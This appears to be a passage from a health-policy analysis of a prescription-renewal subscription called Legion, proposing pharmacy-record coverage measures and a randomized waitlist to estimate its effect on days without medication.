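- Do you have health insurance, and which county do you live in?
- Have you already run out of tablets, and for how many days?

Legion would be selling convenience rather than wider access if nine out of ten subscribers already had a prescriber who would have renewed within two days, but the state's case for the service would be much stronger if half had no prescriber.

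Pharmacy records could then show whether people went without medication less often. Researchers commonly calculate the share of days on which a patient had tablets available, so someone with enough for 162 of 180 days scores 90%. This measure can't confirm that patients took the tablets they collected, but it would detect gaps caused by late renewals.

Comparing subscribers before and after they join could mislead, because people may sign up just after running out of medication, when their next few months would probably have gone better anyway. Legion could use its waitlist to avoid this. If 400 eligible people were waiting, it could admit 200 at random and the rest three months later, while everyone remained free to use their own doctor or pharmacist. The difference between the two groups in days without medication over those three months would be a fair estimate of the subscription's effect.
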